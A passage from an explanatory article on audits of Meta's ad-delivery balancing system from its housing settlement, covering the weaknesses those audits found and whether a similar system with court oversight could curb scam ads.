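Guidehouse raised six points about the method, including the privacy noise and some missing views, but concluded that none of them changed the result. It calculated the shares from totals that Meta supplied and ran no ads itself. Meta also paid for the review.

In their 2025 audit, Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical ads with and without Meta's system. They confirmed that the system reduced skew, but found that it also raised the cost of reaching each person. In their tests, splitting the budget between groups reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, than Meta's system did.

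The audit also found weaknesses in the settlement's targets. They count views rather than people, so Meta could balance an ad seen by 600 men and 400 women by showing it 200 more times to women who had already seen it. Meta could also meet the targets by showing the ad to fewer people in the better-served group, or by correcting only small advertisers' ads, since an ad with 1,000 views counts as much as one with a million.

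Some of these faults would matter less for scam ads. Making housing ads more expensive deprives people of opportunities, but making suspected scam ads more expensive is often the goal, and having them reach fewer people would also be welcome. Meta could also go beyond balancing the audience for scam ads and aim to show them to susceptible people less than their share.

But Meta would need a way to identify those people. Past clicks on scam ads are probably the best sign it already has, and the system could use group totals without revealing any individual's history to advertisers. Meta would also have to decide which ads to include, and it couldn't rely on scammers to label their own. Housing advertisers do label theirs, and Meta checks for unlabeled ones.

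Oversight would be necessary too, because outsiders can't see the results. The Justice Department arranged for a court to supervise the housing system until June 27, 2026. A similar arrangement for scam ads would need to count losses as well as views. It also could not measure each ad separately, because the housing targets apply only to ads with at least 300 views, and scam ads in the Gen study averaged about 67. Meta would have to combine the results for many suspicious ads before it could detect and correct a skew.
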